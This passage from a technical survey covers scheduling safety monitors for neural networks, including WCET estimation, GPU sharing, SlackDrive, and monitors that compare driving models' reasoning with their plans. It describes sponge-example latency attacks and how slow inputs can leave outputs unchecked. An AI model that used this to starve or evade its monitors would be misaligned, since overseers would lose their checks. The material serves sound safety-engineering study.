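The correction took only two new measurements. The remaining error percentages are small, but the errors may matter more than expected because late results tend to come in bursts. Kang recorded up to 16 in a row, and in some conditions a late result was followed by another 74% of the time. A control loop that can tolerate an occasional late result may fail when 16 arrive in a row.

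Another of Kang's experiments more closely resembles a host running alongside a monitor. A language model generated text while a vision network ran on the same GPU ten times a second. The language model's median time per token barely changed, but 31% of tokens overlapped with the vision network's work and took 42 to 43 ms. With a deadline of 28 ms, which looked safe if one ignored the vision network, 32% of tokens were late. Kang's method, which measures the two together, accepted no deadline shorter than 44 ms, at which 0.11% of tokens were late.

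Kang accepts a setting if at most 2% of results are late. That rate may be acceptable for a chatbot but is far too high for a hard deadline.

A monitor can also take longer per run when it runs less often. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026), a small network took 0.089 ms per run on a CPU core when it ran 1,000 times a second, but 0.228 ms when it ran 400 times a second. The GPU also slowed down under light load. Designers should therefore time a monitor at the rate it will run in use.

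### A separate processor for the monitor

Giving the monitor its own processor avoids most of these problems. Neither the host nor the monitor waits for the other's kernels, and a software update to one cannot take processor time from the other. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, a dedicated A100 ran neural networks 1,000 times a second. In the second half of each test, the slowest run took at most 0.045 ms longer than the median. None of the shared GPUs described above showed timing this regular.

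A dedicated GPU still needs a CPU to serve it promptly. When four other programs competed for the CPU core that controlled the GPU, one network missed 18,937 of 20,000 deadlines. Giving the network's control program real-time priority solved the problem.

A small monitor may not need a GPU. In the first tests for the same study, that network ran much more slowly on the A100 than on a CPU core. Such a monitor could run on a spare CPU core, where Linux can enforce its time budget.

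The main objection to separate hardware is that it costs money, uses power, adds weight and may often be idle. Operators already struggle to keep GPUs busy. Hu and colleagues cite average GPU use of about 52% in a Microsoft cluster and less than 25% in an Alibaba cluster.

A cheaper choice is a second accelerator on the same chip, such as a neural processing unit (NPU), which runs only neural networks. But it shares memory and power with the GPU. Shen and colleagues used XSched to give an NPU task priority over other NPU work while a memory-heavy program ran on the GPU. On two different chips, the task's 99th-percentile latency was still 1.55 and 1.67 times as high as when it ran alone. When XSched could also pause the GPU program, the figures fell to 1.09 and 1.18. Pausing the GPU is possible only if its work can wait. If the monitor runs on the NPU and the host on the GPU, pausing the GPU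 to speed up the monitor would delay the host.

A separate board removes this competition, but the data has to travel further. Zou and colleagues note that copies between CPU and accelerator memory generally cannot be interrupted, so a large copy can delay an urgent one. Designers have to allow for this time in the verdict deadline. Separate hardware is usually the better choice for a monitor that guards against serious harm and has time for the transfer, because its timing depends on far fewer factors that can't be bounded.

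### Which guarantees survive

A host deadline can remain a hard guarantee on a shared GPU if designers can bound the host's running time, the interference from memory and clock changes, and the longest piece of monitor work that the scheduler cannot interrupt. In the example, the host and its interference take 7 ms, which leaves 3 ms for the uninterruptible work and any switching.

A scheduler can protect hard deadlines without preemption. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* describes a safeguard for accelerators that cannot pause their work. Before the system starts, designers prepare a schedule in which every hard task takes its WCET and still finishes on time. At run time, the safeguard lets other work start only if the hard tasks can still meet their deadlines. Otherwise, it returns to the prepared schedule.

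The safeguard can cancel soft work partway through and discard the result, so a monitor in the soft group could lose its verdict whenever the host needs the accelerator. Putting the monitor in the hard group guarantees its verdict, but designers then need a worst-case execution time (WCET) for the monitor too.

Nobody can prove these bounds on most GPUs, so designers have to rely on measurements. The guarantee is then statistical, such as a deadline miss rate below 1% with a particular chip, memory speed, power limit and mix of programs. Fixing the clock speeds and using MIG make the measurements more reliable, but designers have to measure again if any of these conditions changes.

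Designers can still guarantee a response to a missing verdict by adding a supervising thread like the one in Deos. If the thread has its own CPU reservation and wakes at each verdict deadline, it can start a fallback on time however long the GPU takes, as long as the fallback does not need the GPU.

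## Inputs that change how long a neural network runs

Every server budget and slack calculation starts from how long a program can run. For a neural network, this is much easier to determine if the amount of work does not depend on the input.

### Networks with a fixed amount of work

Many networks do nearly the same arithmetic on every input of a given size. *Serving DNNs like Clockwork* (2020) reports that such a network's running time is predictable if it runs alone on a GPU.

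Engineers can prove an upper bound on a neural network's running time if the processor is simple enough. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) analyses a small racing car whose neural controller must produce a command every 100 ms. On Patmos, a processor designed for timing analysis, the controller is guaranteed to finish within 82.83 ms. The guarantee holds only with fixed-point arithmetic, because the analysis is too inaccurate for floating-point. Aircraft engineers are working on similar proofs for multi-core processors. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) generate predictable code for neural networks on these processors and support it with worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis.

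A neural network's running time can vary on a GPU even when its arithmetic is fixed. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) reports ten timed runs of a network whose code had no branches or variable loops. One layer always took about 0.32 ms, but the whole network took anywhere from 16 to 54 ms. Given how the code was written, the variation must have come from the hardware, and the paper concludes that a worst-case execution time (WCET) cannot be guaranteed on such a chip. *MultiVic* (2025) proposes a processor designed to run neural networks with predictable timing.

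### Boxes, exits and tokens

The amount of work varies when a later step depends on the network's output. An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes, and a filtering step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, timed five detectors on street scenes. For four of them, the time spent after the main network had finished correlated strongly with the number of objects detected (0.91 to 0.98). For YOLOv3, the correlation was only 0.43, and the total running time hardly differed between city streets and open roads.

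*Can't Slow me Down* (2024) explains that a detector's filtering time grows with the square of the number of boxes once that number passes a threshold. Tests on ordinary streets may never reach the threshold, so a designer could wrongly conclude from the steady timings that the detector's running time has a safe maximum.

Early-exit networks can stop at one of several exits once an answer seems clear, which shortens the average run but not the longest one. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, warn that an attacker can cancel this saving. Under sustained load, the running time can then approach or exceed that of a network without early exits.

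Running time varies most in language models, because they keep producing tokens until they generate a stop signal. Gu and colleagues mention a report that one innocuous-looking prompt led a reasoning model to generate tens of thousands of tokens. At 100 tokens a second, 20,000 tokens take more than three minutes.

### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed how much inputs of ordinary size can slow a network. They searched for inputs that made a model use as much time or energy as possible and compared them with natural inputs of the same size.

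| System | Effect of the costliest inputs |
|---|---|
| Language model judging grammar | Up to 1.3 times the GPU time |
| Language model working out what a pronoun refers to | Up to 21 times the GPU time |
| English–German translation model from 2018 | 26 times the GPU time |
| Image classifiers | 1–3% more energy on a simulated chip |
| Microsoft's Azure translation service | Response time up from 1 ms to 6 s |

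The image classifiers did the same arithmetic on every input, so only a chip that skips multiplications by zero would use noticeably more energy for some images than others. On real GPUs, the differences were too small to measure reliably. The translation models could produce longer outputs, so their running time could increase much more. Azure, for example, returned thousands of characters for a 50-character request.

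The Azure result shows that a commercial service was vulnerable, but the 6,000-fold increase is weak evidence about any particular model because the researchers did not know what ran behind the service. Timings also varied on their own machines, in some cases by a factor of ten between two similar servers. Microsoft has since worked with the researchers to publicise the attack.

A monitor that checks only answer quality could miss such an attack. Azure's translator gave its slow outputs confidence scores above 0.9. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend also monitoring signals such as running time and repetition.

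### Bounds, maxima and percentiles

A proved bound, such as the 82.83 ms for the racing car, covers every input that the analysis allows, while a measured maximum covers only the runs that were timed. Gu and colleagues reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum established by proof or exhaustive testing, because most attack studies find slow inputs without showing that no slower ones exist. By that standard, many published worst-case execution times (WCETs) for networks on GPUs are not worst cases. For example, Fakhim Babaei and Chantem describe an earlier scheduler that took its figures from ten-minute simulations.

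Reserving enough time for the longest measured run can be both wasteful and unsafe. In one set of measurements that Liu and colleagues discuss, LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, took up to 340 ms but finished in less than 160 ms on more than 95% of runs. A designer who reserves 340 ms will therefore have at least 180 ms of dynamic slack on most runs. However, the measurements don't rule out a longer run, such as one of 400 ms, which would exceed the reservation.

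Reserving less time can make run times vary more. Liu and colleagues ran YOLOv3 under Linux's deadline class with a deadline of either 225 ms, its longest observed time, or 200 ms, its average. With no competing program, the standard deviation was 13% of the mean with the longer deadline, 27% with the shorter one, and 2% under Linux's default scheduler. These figures, from the paper's own table, contradict its conclusion that using the average gives steadier timings.

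A 95th percentile does not show how slow the slowest 5% of runs are. *VLAFlow* (2026) reports 100 timings for a model that turns camera images into robot movements. The median and 95th percentile were close, at 74.5 ms and 78.2 ms, but the mean was 81.1 ms, so the slowest five runs must have averaged at least 172 ms.

Car makers and chip companies commonly compare systems by tail latency, the time within which all but a small share of runs finish. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry benchmark that uses the 99.9th percentile for driving tasks and the 90th for an in-car assistant based on a language model, because the assistant is not critical to safety. The working group chose 99.9% as a compromise, because a higher percentile needs more samples and the group wanted a test to take about a day rather than weeks.

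A network that runs 10 times a second runs 36,000 times an hour. If its deadline equals its 99.9th-percentile latency, up to 36 of those runs may be late, or one every 100 seconds on average. The percentile does not show how late they are or whether they happen in a row.

Testing for much rarer delays takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that a network is late no more than once in 1,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 108 million independent runs without a late result, or 125 days of continuous testing. The test inputs would also have to resemble those on the road, and the test would not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

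### Late verdicts and slack that never existed

The damage from exceeding an estimated running time depends on whether the monitor or a host task overruns. Tasks A and B from the first section can serve as an example, with B as an object detector whose estimated WCET is 5 ms. The slack stealer gives a monitor 3 ms when both tasks arrive.

| Case | Monitor finishes | B finishes (deadline 12 ms) |
|---|---|---|
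| All estimates are correct | 3 ms | 12 ms |
| The monitor needs 5 ms instead of 3 | 14 ms | 12 ms |
| B needs 7 ms instead of 5 | 3 ms | 14 ms (late) |

If the monitor overruns, the scheduler stops it at 3 ms and lets it resume at 12 ms, when there is slack again. The host is on time, but the monitor's verdict comes 11 ms later than planned.

If B overruns, the monitor seems to work correctly, but it has used time that B needed. With a correct WCET of 7 ms, the scheduler would have found only 1 ms of slack. Cutting off the monitor at the end of its allowance does not help, because the allowance was too large.

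### Whether slack shrinks when checking matters most

A monitor that runs on slack would be least useful if the host took longest on the inputs that most needed checking. There is some evidence that this happens in crowded scenes. *Framework for Quality Evaluation of Smart Roadside Infrastructure Sensors* (2023) found that tracking took longer when there were more objects in a frame, while the detection score fell. Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a detector that misses each object 2% of the time will miss at least one in about 10% of frames with five objects and 45% of frames with thirty. But detection time showed no link with the number of objects, so only part of the host slowed down.

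Yuhas and Easwaran allow for a similar link in their braking system. They assume that the anomaly detector's deadline misses do not depend on whether there is an obstacle, but they do not assume this of the object detector, which has to filter bounding boxes. If obstacles produce more boxes, filtering takes longer, and the object detector is more likely to miss its deadline when the car needs to brake.

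Unusual text can also take longer to process, even when nobody chose it to be slow. On the pronoun task, Shumailov and colleagues found that random strings of 50 characters took ten times as long as natural text of the same length.

Bad weather can have the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues added artificial rain to street images and timed two networks.

| Rain | Faster R-CNN (objects) | PINet (lanes) |
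|---|---|---|
| None | 320.7 ms | 228.9 ms |
| 25 mm an hour | 326.5 ms | 216.9 ms |
| 100 mm an hour | 319.3 ms | 205.9 ms |
| 200 mm an hour | 309.1 ms | 190.4 ms |

In the heaviest rain, both networks ran faster because they found fewer possible objects and lanes to process. A monitor would have had more slack when the host was probably missing objects or lanes.

Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, tested early-exit networks on images with faults such as noise and blur. The networks needed more computation than on clean images to match their final layer's accuracy, but they also stopped more often before reaching an exit that would have given the right answer. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, point out that designers usually set the stopping threshold on a fixed set of examples, and that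 a network can be overconfident in a wrong answer. In *Adaptive Computation Modules* (2023), average computation also changed as the images got worse.

The argument therefore holds only for some inputs. In these studies, running time depends more on how much the network finds to process than on how unfamiliar the input is. Slack is likely to shrink at a busy junction and may grow in heavy rain. A short run doesn't indicate safety either, because a detector that misses half the pedestrians has fewer boxes to filter.

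A link between slow inputs and errors can greatly increase the share of errors that go unchecked. Suppose 5% of images slow the host so much that no time is left for a check. If errors are equally common on all images, 5% of errors go unchecked. If they are ten times as common on the slow images, the share rises to 34%. As with OP-DFI, an attacker can create this link deliberately.

### Caps and cut-offs

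The simplest defence is to limit the work. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on what enters a computationally heavy step from limits on what leaves it. Limits on the output do not reduce the work inside the step. *BlitzNet* (2017), an object detector, uses both. For each type of object, it passes only the 400 highest-scoring boxes to the filter and keeps at most 50 of those the filter returns. The first limit saves time because, if the filter compares every pair, 400 boxes need about 80,000 comparisons and 4,000 need about 8 million.

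BlitzNet's limits had little effect on accuracy in tests. But a cap is safe only if the discarded work is unimportant. If an input produces hundreds of false boxes, the network could discard the box around a real pedestrian and finish on time with a wrong result. Similarly, a language-model monitor that reasons before it answers could reach its token limit without giving a verdict.

A cut-off limits running time directly. Shumailov and colleagues propose measuring natural inputs, setting a threshold, and returning an error for any input that exceeds it. They consider this enough to stop an attacker from draining a battery. For a self-driving car, they recommend designing for the worst case and adding a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in its lane while alerting the driver.

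A cut-off on running time works only if the scheduler can stop the network mid-run, which is difficult on most accelerators. It also needs a default action that is safe to use often. If an attacker can trigger the cut-off at will, a car that stops in its lane by default becomes a hazard to the traffic behind it.

Some slowdowns need no defence because the system still meets its deadline. For example, if a system takes 60 ms and has a 100 ms deadline, an attacker who makes a 2 ms step ten times slower raises the total to 78 ms, which is still on time. Slowing a 30 ms step by the same factor raises the total to 330 ms and misses the deadline. Gu and colleagues therefore advise assessing the whole system, including its slack, existing limits and fallback, rather than the slowdown of one model.

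### Estimating rare delays

Probabilistic worst-case execution time (WCET) analysis replaces the absolute bound with a time that a run has only a stated, very small probability of exceeding. One common method, extreme value theory, fits a curve to the longest measured times and extends it to times too rare to measure.

Estimates of rare, long run times depend heavily on the shape of the curve used to extrapolate from measurements. Suppose one run in 1,000 takes longer than 100 ms and one in 10,000 takes longer than 150 ms. If every further tenfold drop in probability adds another 50 ms, one run in a billion takes longer than 400 ms. If every drop instead multiplies the time by 1.5, the figure is 1,139 ms. The two measurements fit both curves equally well. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) warns that choosing the type of curve in advance can give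 unsafe estimates.

Other methods avoid choosing a curve by using inequalities that hold for any distribution, and *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (2025) belongs to this group. The best-known is Markov's inequality, which in its general form gives

$$P(X \ge t) \le \frac{E[X^k]}{t^k}$$

where X is the running time and E[X<sup>k</sup>] is the average of its k-th power. For the second Duckiebot detector, which averaged 53.3 ms, k = 1 shows that at most 27% of runs take 200 ms or longer. With k = 2, the limit is 11%. Higher powers can give tighter limits, but their averages depend strongly on the longest runs, which a short test may not include.

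Both methods assume that the measured runs are representative of those in service. This may be reasonable for a network that does a fixed amount of work and whose timing varies only with the hardware. It is much less safe for a network whose work depends on its input, because a new city or season can change the distribution. The probability means little against an attacker, who can send the same rare input every time.

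### An ordinary and a pessimistic budget

Mixed-criticality scheduling gives a critical task two budgets. *Efficient Schedulability Test for Dynamic-Priority Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Systems* (2020) traces the idea to a 2007 model by Vestal, in which each task has several worst-case execution time (WCET) estimates with different levels of confidence. *Enabling Mixed criticality applications for the Versal AI-Engines* (2026) describes a version in which the system normally relies on a task's expected execution time. If a task runs longer than that, the system switches to the pessimistic estimate and may take time from less critical tasks.

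Suppose a host runs every 100 ms, with an ordinary budget of 60 ms and a pessimistic one of 90 ms, and a monitor then needs 30 ms to check the output. Always reserving 90 ms for the host would leave only 10 ms for the monitor, but both fit in ordinary mode. If the host is still running after 60 ms, the scheduler drops the monitor and lets the host continue.

This protects the host without wasting 30 ms on every normal run. But it treats the monitor as less critical, so any input that takes the host past 60 ms may go unchecked. If 5% of inputs take that long, 1,800 outputs an hour have no verdict. Making the monitor as critical as the host would require 120 ms of processor time in every 100 ms. A simpler check that takes at most 10 ms would fit even in the pessimistic case.

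The switch gives an early warning, here after 60 ms, so the system can prepare a fallback before the host produces its output. A refused check under slack stealing also gives early warning.

Dropping the monitor completely may be unnecessary. *Execution time budget assignment for mixed criticality systems* (2024) uses the variability of running times to calculate budgets for less critical tasks, which protects the critical tasks without always stopping the others. Such budgets could reduce the number of missing verdicts from a monitor, but only if the measured variability also holds for unfamiliar inputs.

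The host's guarantee still depends on the pessimistic estimate. If 90 ms is only the longest run seen in testing, a more crowded scene could take 110 ms. The host would then miss its deadline even though the scheduler had already dropped the monitor.

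## Driving models that adjust their own computing time

A host that is about to run late can do less work itself instead of taking time from its monitor. *SlackDrive* (Pei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for DriveDreamer-Policy, a neural network that predicts how a traffic scene will develop and plans the car's path. Before each plan, SlackDrive estimates how much computation the network can finish in time. The system has no monitor, and SlackDrive uses all the slack to improve the plans.

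### Choosing a budget for the next plan

The network turns camera images into visual tokens, and planning takes longer when there are more tokens. Pei and colleagues measured three settings on 10,439 driving scenes. The driving score, out of 100, combines safety, comfort and progress.

| Visual tokens | Normal running time | Average score | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 54 ms | 62.88 | 14.9% |
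| 432 | 84 ms | 81.18 | 4.8% |
| All | 226 ms | 88.48 | 1.7% |

After each plan, SlackDrive divides the actual running time by the normal time for that setting. A result of 1.5 means that the computer took 50% longer than normal. SlackDrive keeps a running average μ of these load figures and a measure σ of how far recent figures strayed from it. A setting with normal time L is allowed for the next plan if

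$$L\,(\mu + \kappa\sigma) \le \tau$$

where τ is the time limit and κ sets the safety margin. SlackDrive picks the allowed setting with the highest average score. If no setting passes the test, it uses the fastest one, and the plan may be late.

Suppose the limit is 250 ms, κ is 2, and each new measurement has a weight of 20%. At first μ is 1 and σ is 0, so the network uses all its tokens. Then other programs slow the computer and a plan takes 339 ms, which is late. The average load μ rises to 1.1 and σ rises to 0.22. SlackDrive now allows for 350 ms with all tokens and 130 ms with 432 tokens, so it switches to 432. Even if the computer returns to normal speed at once, the next 15 plans use 432 tokens.

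SlackDrive therefore cannot prevent the first late plan after a sudden rise in load, and it gives no firm limit on how often plans are late. If μ and σ were the true mean and standard deviation of the next load figure, a κ of about 10 would keep late plans to 1% at most. Even with a standard deviation of only 5% of the mean, that would require allowing 50% more than the average running time. Pei and colleagues instead tune κ on recorded running times, so they measure the rate of late plans without guaranteeing a limit.

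### Driving scores under a time limit

The main test used 4,966 scenes under a fluctuating load, and late plans scored zero. Pei and colleagues compared SlackDrive with fixed settings and with methods that remove or merge tokens inside the network.

| Time limit | All tokens | Best token-reduction method | Always 432 tokens | SlackDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 ms | 0 | 0 | 81.13 | 83.29 |
| 250 ms | 21.27 | 38.27 | 81.13 | 85.93 |
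| 340 ms | 52.20 | 86.16 | 81.13 | 87.77 |

The zeros for token reduction at 180 ms are weak evidence against those methods, because their normal running times were 182 to 188 ms and slightly stronger settings might have scored well. The fixed 432-token setting is a fairer comparison, and SlackDrive beat it by 2.2 to 6.6 points. The paper reports two different results for a 130 ms limit: 76.71 against 63.03 for the best alternative, and 68.39 against 52.95.

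Fewer than 1% of SlackDrive's plans were late at limits of 130 ms or more. Below 130 ms the share of late plans rose sharply, because even 135 tokens often took too long. SlackDrive helped most under heavy, sustained load. When the load jumped at random from one plan to the next, it did worse than the best fixed setting, because recent running times did not predict the next one.

Using all tokens instead of 432 changed the score by less than one point in 53% of the 10,439 scenes. All tokens scored higher in 28% of scenes and 432 tokens in 19%. But the car caused a collision only with 432 tokens in 352 scenes, and only with all tokens in 26. SlackDrive sets the number of tokens by average score and current load, so it cannot identify those 352 scenes.

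### Giving the time to a monitor

With a 250 ms limit and normal load, a plan with all tokens leaves 24 ms unused, while a plan with 432 tokens leaves 166 ms. The 166 ms is enough for a substantial check, but the check would have to make up for a worse plan. In the 10,439 scenes, the car caused 501 collisions with 432 tokens and 175 with all tokens. To bring the 501 down to 175, a monitor would have to catch about 65% of them early enough for a fallback to prevent them, without causing new collisions through false alarms.

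The monitor would also run out of time when the plans were least reliable, so the car would follow them unchecked. If the load triples, a plan with 432 tokens takes 252 ms and no longer fits. A plan with 135 tokens takes 162 ms and leaves 88 ms, but a check that normally takes 30 ms would need 90 ms if it slowed down by the same factor.

SlackDrive's method could still help schedule a monitor. Designers could add combinations of token count and monitoring time to its table, such as 432 tokens with a 100 ms check, and measure how well the car drives with each. The driving score would have to include what the car does after an alarm, since otherwise the monitor would use time without improving the score.

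### A part that always finishes

Accepting a rougher result to meet a deadline is a much older idea. *Scheduling Real-Time, Periodic Jobs Using Imprecise Results* (Liu, Lin and Natarajan, 1987) covers tasks whose results get better, or at least no worse, the longer they run. One example is Newton's method, which solves an equation by improving an estimate step by step. The system it describes saves the latest estimate with an indication of its error. If the scheduler stops the task at its deadline, the program that requested the result can check whether the estimate is good enough.

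This approach became known as imprecise computation. *Scheduling Periodic Jobs That Allow Imprecise Results* divides each task into a mandatory part, which must finish by the deadline, and an optional part that improves the result. SlackDrive has no mandatory part. It must choose a setting before the network starts, and a network stopped halfway produces no plan.

Yao, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Scheduling Real-time Deep Learning Services as Imprecise Computations*, divided an image classifier into stages, each ending with an answer and a confidence score. Only the first stage is mandatory. To decide which image gets another stage, the scheduler can assume that each stage halves the gap between the current confidence and 100%. An image at 60% confidence would rise to 80% and one at 90% only to 95%, so the less certain image goes first. The GPU cannot interrupt a stage, so the scheduler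 subtracts one stage's running time from every deadline. Accuracy rose by 10% to 20% with almost no missed deadlines.

A monitor built this way would return some verdict after its first stage, but like an early-exit network, could stop too soon when it was confidently wrong.

Many checks give no useful answer until they finish, so starting one without enough time to complete it wastes processor time. *Scheduling imprecise computation tasks with 0/1-constraint* (Ho, Leung and Wei) studies optional parts that the scheduler must either complete or skip. Shortening the host's computation can also make the check take longer. *Algorithms for Scheduling Real-Time Tasks with Input Error and End-to-End Deadlines* (Feng and Liu, 1997) models chains of tasks in which a rough result from one task increases the work for the next.

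### Comparing a model's reasons with its path

Some driving models explain each plan in words, so a monitor can compare the explanation with the plan. *Drive the Thoughts* describes monitors that raise an alarm if, for example, the explanation includes a lane change but the planned path stays in the same lane.

The researchers collected 150 plans from Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model made by Nvidia, and labelled them by hand. In a third of the plans the reasoning was unreliable, often because it described something that was not there. The monitors cannot detect this, so the researchers tested them on the other 100 plans. In 26 of these, the path did not match the reasoning. Nine paths were unsafe, and seven of those were among the 26.

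The simplest monitor uses fixed rules to convert the text and the path into labels, then compares the labels. The others use an AI model to judge whether the text matches the path. These judges did better when they were given the path's position relative to the lane, because a car following a bend can otherwise seem to be changing lanes. The table shows results for judges given this information.

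| Monitor | Mismatches found (of 26) | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 2 | 20 | 2.1 ms |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 7 | 38 | 102 ms |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 7 | 18 | Not measured |

A new plan arrives every 100 ms. The fixed rules easily keep up but miss most unsafe plans. Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, is slightly too slow at the median, and 5% of its checks take more than 156 ms. DeepSeek could check about one plan in 38. Each plan covers 6.4 seconds, so a late verdict could still be relevant, but by then the car would be following a much newer plan.

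Seven of nine is 78%, above the 65% that a monitor would need to break even in the SlackDrive example, but nine cases are very few and come from a different driving model. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Even Opus 5.5 flagged 20% of the safe plans, which would mean about two false alarms a second at ten plans a second. Waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of the Qwen judge's alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches it found from 88% to 60%. That judge would need about a minute to check two plans one after the other.

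The researchers ran all these tests on recorded plans, so no alarm ever changed how the car drove.

### A two-stage monitor

Following the idea of imprecise computation, a monitor could have a quick check that always runs and a fuller one that runs when there is time. The design below is an illustration, not a published system.

Suppose a car needs a checked plan every 250 ms and its planner uses 432 tokens. The quick check tests whether the path leaves the road or passes too close to a detected object. It needs at most 5 ms on a CPU core, where its server has a budget of 5 ms in every 20 ms. By the calculation for servers, its result arrives within 35 ms, so the plan must be ready by 215 ms. The fuller check normally takes 100 ms on the planner's GPU and gives no answer until it finishes. The scheduler starts it only if it is expected to finish by 250 ms.

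| Load on the GPU | Plan ready | Cheap check done by | Fuller check would finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84 ms | 119 ms | 184 ms |
| 1.3 times normal | 109 ms | 144 ms | 239 ms |
| 1.5 times normal | 126 ms | 161 ms | 276 ms (not started) |
| 2.5 times normal | 210 ms | 245 ms | 460 ms (not started) |

If the plan is not ready by 215 ms, the car starts its fallback. If only the fuller check is missing, the car could slow down until there is time for that check again. The quick check then only has to be good enough for driving at the lower speed.

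The designers also have to decide what the monitor does when its checks disagree. In the model of Liu, Lin and Natarajan, more time never makes the result worse, but adding a second check can make it worse. If either check can stop the car, the monitor catches more hazards but also raises more false alarms. Combined this way, the fixed rules and Opus 5.5 from *Drive the Thoughts* would raise false alarms on between 20 and 38 of the 91 safe plans. If both checks had to agree, the monitor would catch at most two of the nine unsafe plans, because the fixed rules flagged only two of them.

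Those rules are fast enough for the mandatory part but far too weak. The study also tested a simple check for other road users in the area the car could reach within two seconds. It flagged four of the nine unsafe plans and 33 of the 91 safe ones. Scheduling the two stages looks easier than finding a reliable check that takes little computation.

### When the host misses its own deadline

Many large driving models are too slow to leave any slack. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed driving models on an otherwise idle RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. Conventional planners took 63 to 85 ms, while every model that reasons in language or predicts future scenes took 0.49 to 4.1 seconds. Alpamayo 1.5 took 959 ms, almost ten times the 100 ms limit used to judge its monitors. At that speed, a 102 ms check running on a separate processor could keep up with every plan.

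Huang and colleagues then enforced deadlines in a driving simulator, where the car repeated its last command whenever a plan was late. With no deadline, SimLingo, a model that takes about 600 ms to produce a plan, finished every route in one simulated town without a collision. With a deadline of 500 ms, it covered 48% of the route length and collided on 80% of routes. ORION, which takes 1,020 ms, missed all 36,000 of its deadlines and never left the starting point.

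Late plans caused harm mainly because the car kept repeating an old steering command. When the researchers froze the camera images for up to one or three seconds but let the models keep planning with current speed and position, collision rates stayed near normal. A controller that follows the last plan using the car's current position can therefore allow a longer deadline than one that repeats commands.

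The researchers used such a controller on a full-size electric van, with a deadline of 1.2 seconds from camera image to finished plan. In one experiment they delayed each plan from LTF, a small and fast planner, much as a blocking monitor would. The van drove a 143-metre route at up to 4 metres per second with a safety driver.

| Added delay | Median age of the plan in use | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|
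| None | 0.80 s | 5 of 5 |
| 0.5 s | 1.59 s | 3 of 3 |
| 1.0 s | 2.34 s | 3 of 3, with jerky steering |
| 2.0 s | 3.88 s | 0 of 2 |

A blocking check of half a second would probably have been harmless here. At 4 metres per second, the van travels 2 metres in that time, but a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. The added delay also used no computing time, whereas a real monitor on the same computer could slow the planner.

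With the van's usual programs running, including three display tools, one model's median time rose from 627 to 1,334 ms and another's from 509 to 980 ms. Three of the five models that Huang and colleagues timed took longer than 1.2 seconds under this load. They attribute most of the slowdown to the display tools. These tools had no budget, and a monitor installed the same way could make its host miss deadlines.

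Timing only the neural network can also make slack appear where there is none. DriveVA, the model with the highest benchmark score, needed 1.03 seconds for its calculations, which seems to leave 0.17 seconds for a monitor. Preparing the images and publishing the plan brought the median total time to 1.50 seconds, and every plan was late. DriveVA completed none of its five trips on the 143-metre route.

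If a host regularly needs longer than its deadline, there is no slack to steal, and reserving a server for the monitor makes the host even later. If a monitor took 20% of the processor from SimLingo, SimLingo's computing time would rise from 600 ms to 750 ms. Designers first have to make the host fit its deadline by choosing a smaller model, cutting its work as SlackDrive does, or using a controller that can safely follow older plans. They should include any monitor's computing time from the start when working out whether the host fits.

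The other option is to run the check on a remote computer. Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, calculate when a remote computer would answer sooner than the one in the car. Suppose a check takes 80 ms on board and 20 ms remotely, and ten images arrive each second. In their queueing model, the average delay is 400 ms on board and 25 ms remotely, so the remote check is faster if the network adds less than 375 ms. The model assumes that images arrive at random, which exaggerates the queue for a camera that takes images at regular intervals. It also predicts only average delays, but a lost connection can delay a verdict indefinitely. A remote computer could run the fuller check of a two-stage monitor, but the mandatory check would still need reserved time on the car's computer.

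## Output filters around a served language model

A chat service has softer deadlines than a car. A word that appears late does no damage, so the service can often wait for a safety check. But a check can only keep harmful text from users if it finishes before they see it, and a busy service has little computing time to spare.

### How a model answers many users at once

*ConServe* (Qiao, Anzai and colleagues, 2024) describes two phases in answering a request. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once and produces the first token. In decode, it then generates the remaining tokens one at a time. The serving system keeps the model's intermediate results for the text so far in GPU memory, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every token.

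In each decode step, the GPU loads the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic for one user. Serving systems therefore combine many users' requests in a batch, and each step produces a token for each user. A step can also include part of a new user's prompt, which makes that step longer for everyone in the batch.

Providers set targets for the time to first token and the time between tokens. Qiao and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should produce 99% of first tokens within 1.5 seconds and 99% of later tokens within 100 ms, which is faster than most people read. Some providers instead use the average time per token over a whole reply, which can hide a stall. If 99 tokens take 20 ms each and one takes 500 ms, the average is 24.8 ms, so the reply meets a 25 ms target even though the text froze for half a second.

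### Deadlines and slack for tokens

In scheduling terms, each step is a run of the host task, and the target for the time between tokens is its deadline. The slack is the target minus the time the step will take. ConServe estimates that time from the number of tokens to process, P, and the number already in memory, C. With some terms combined, its formula is

$$\text{time} = aP + bP(P + C) + c(P + C) + d$$

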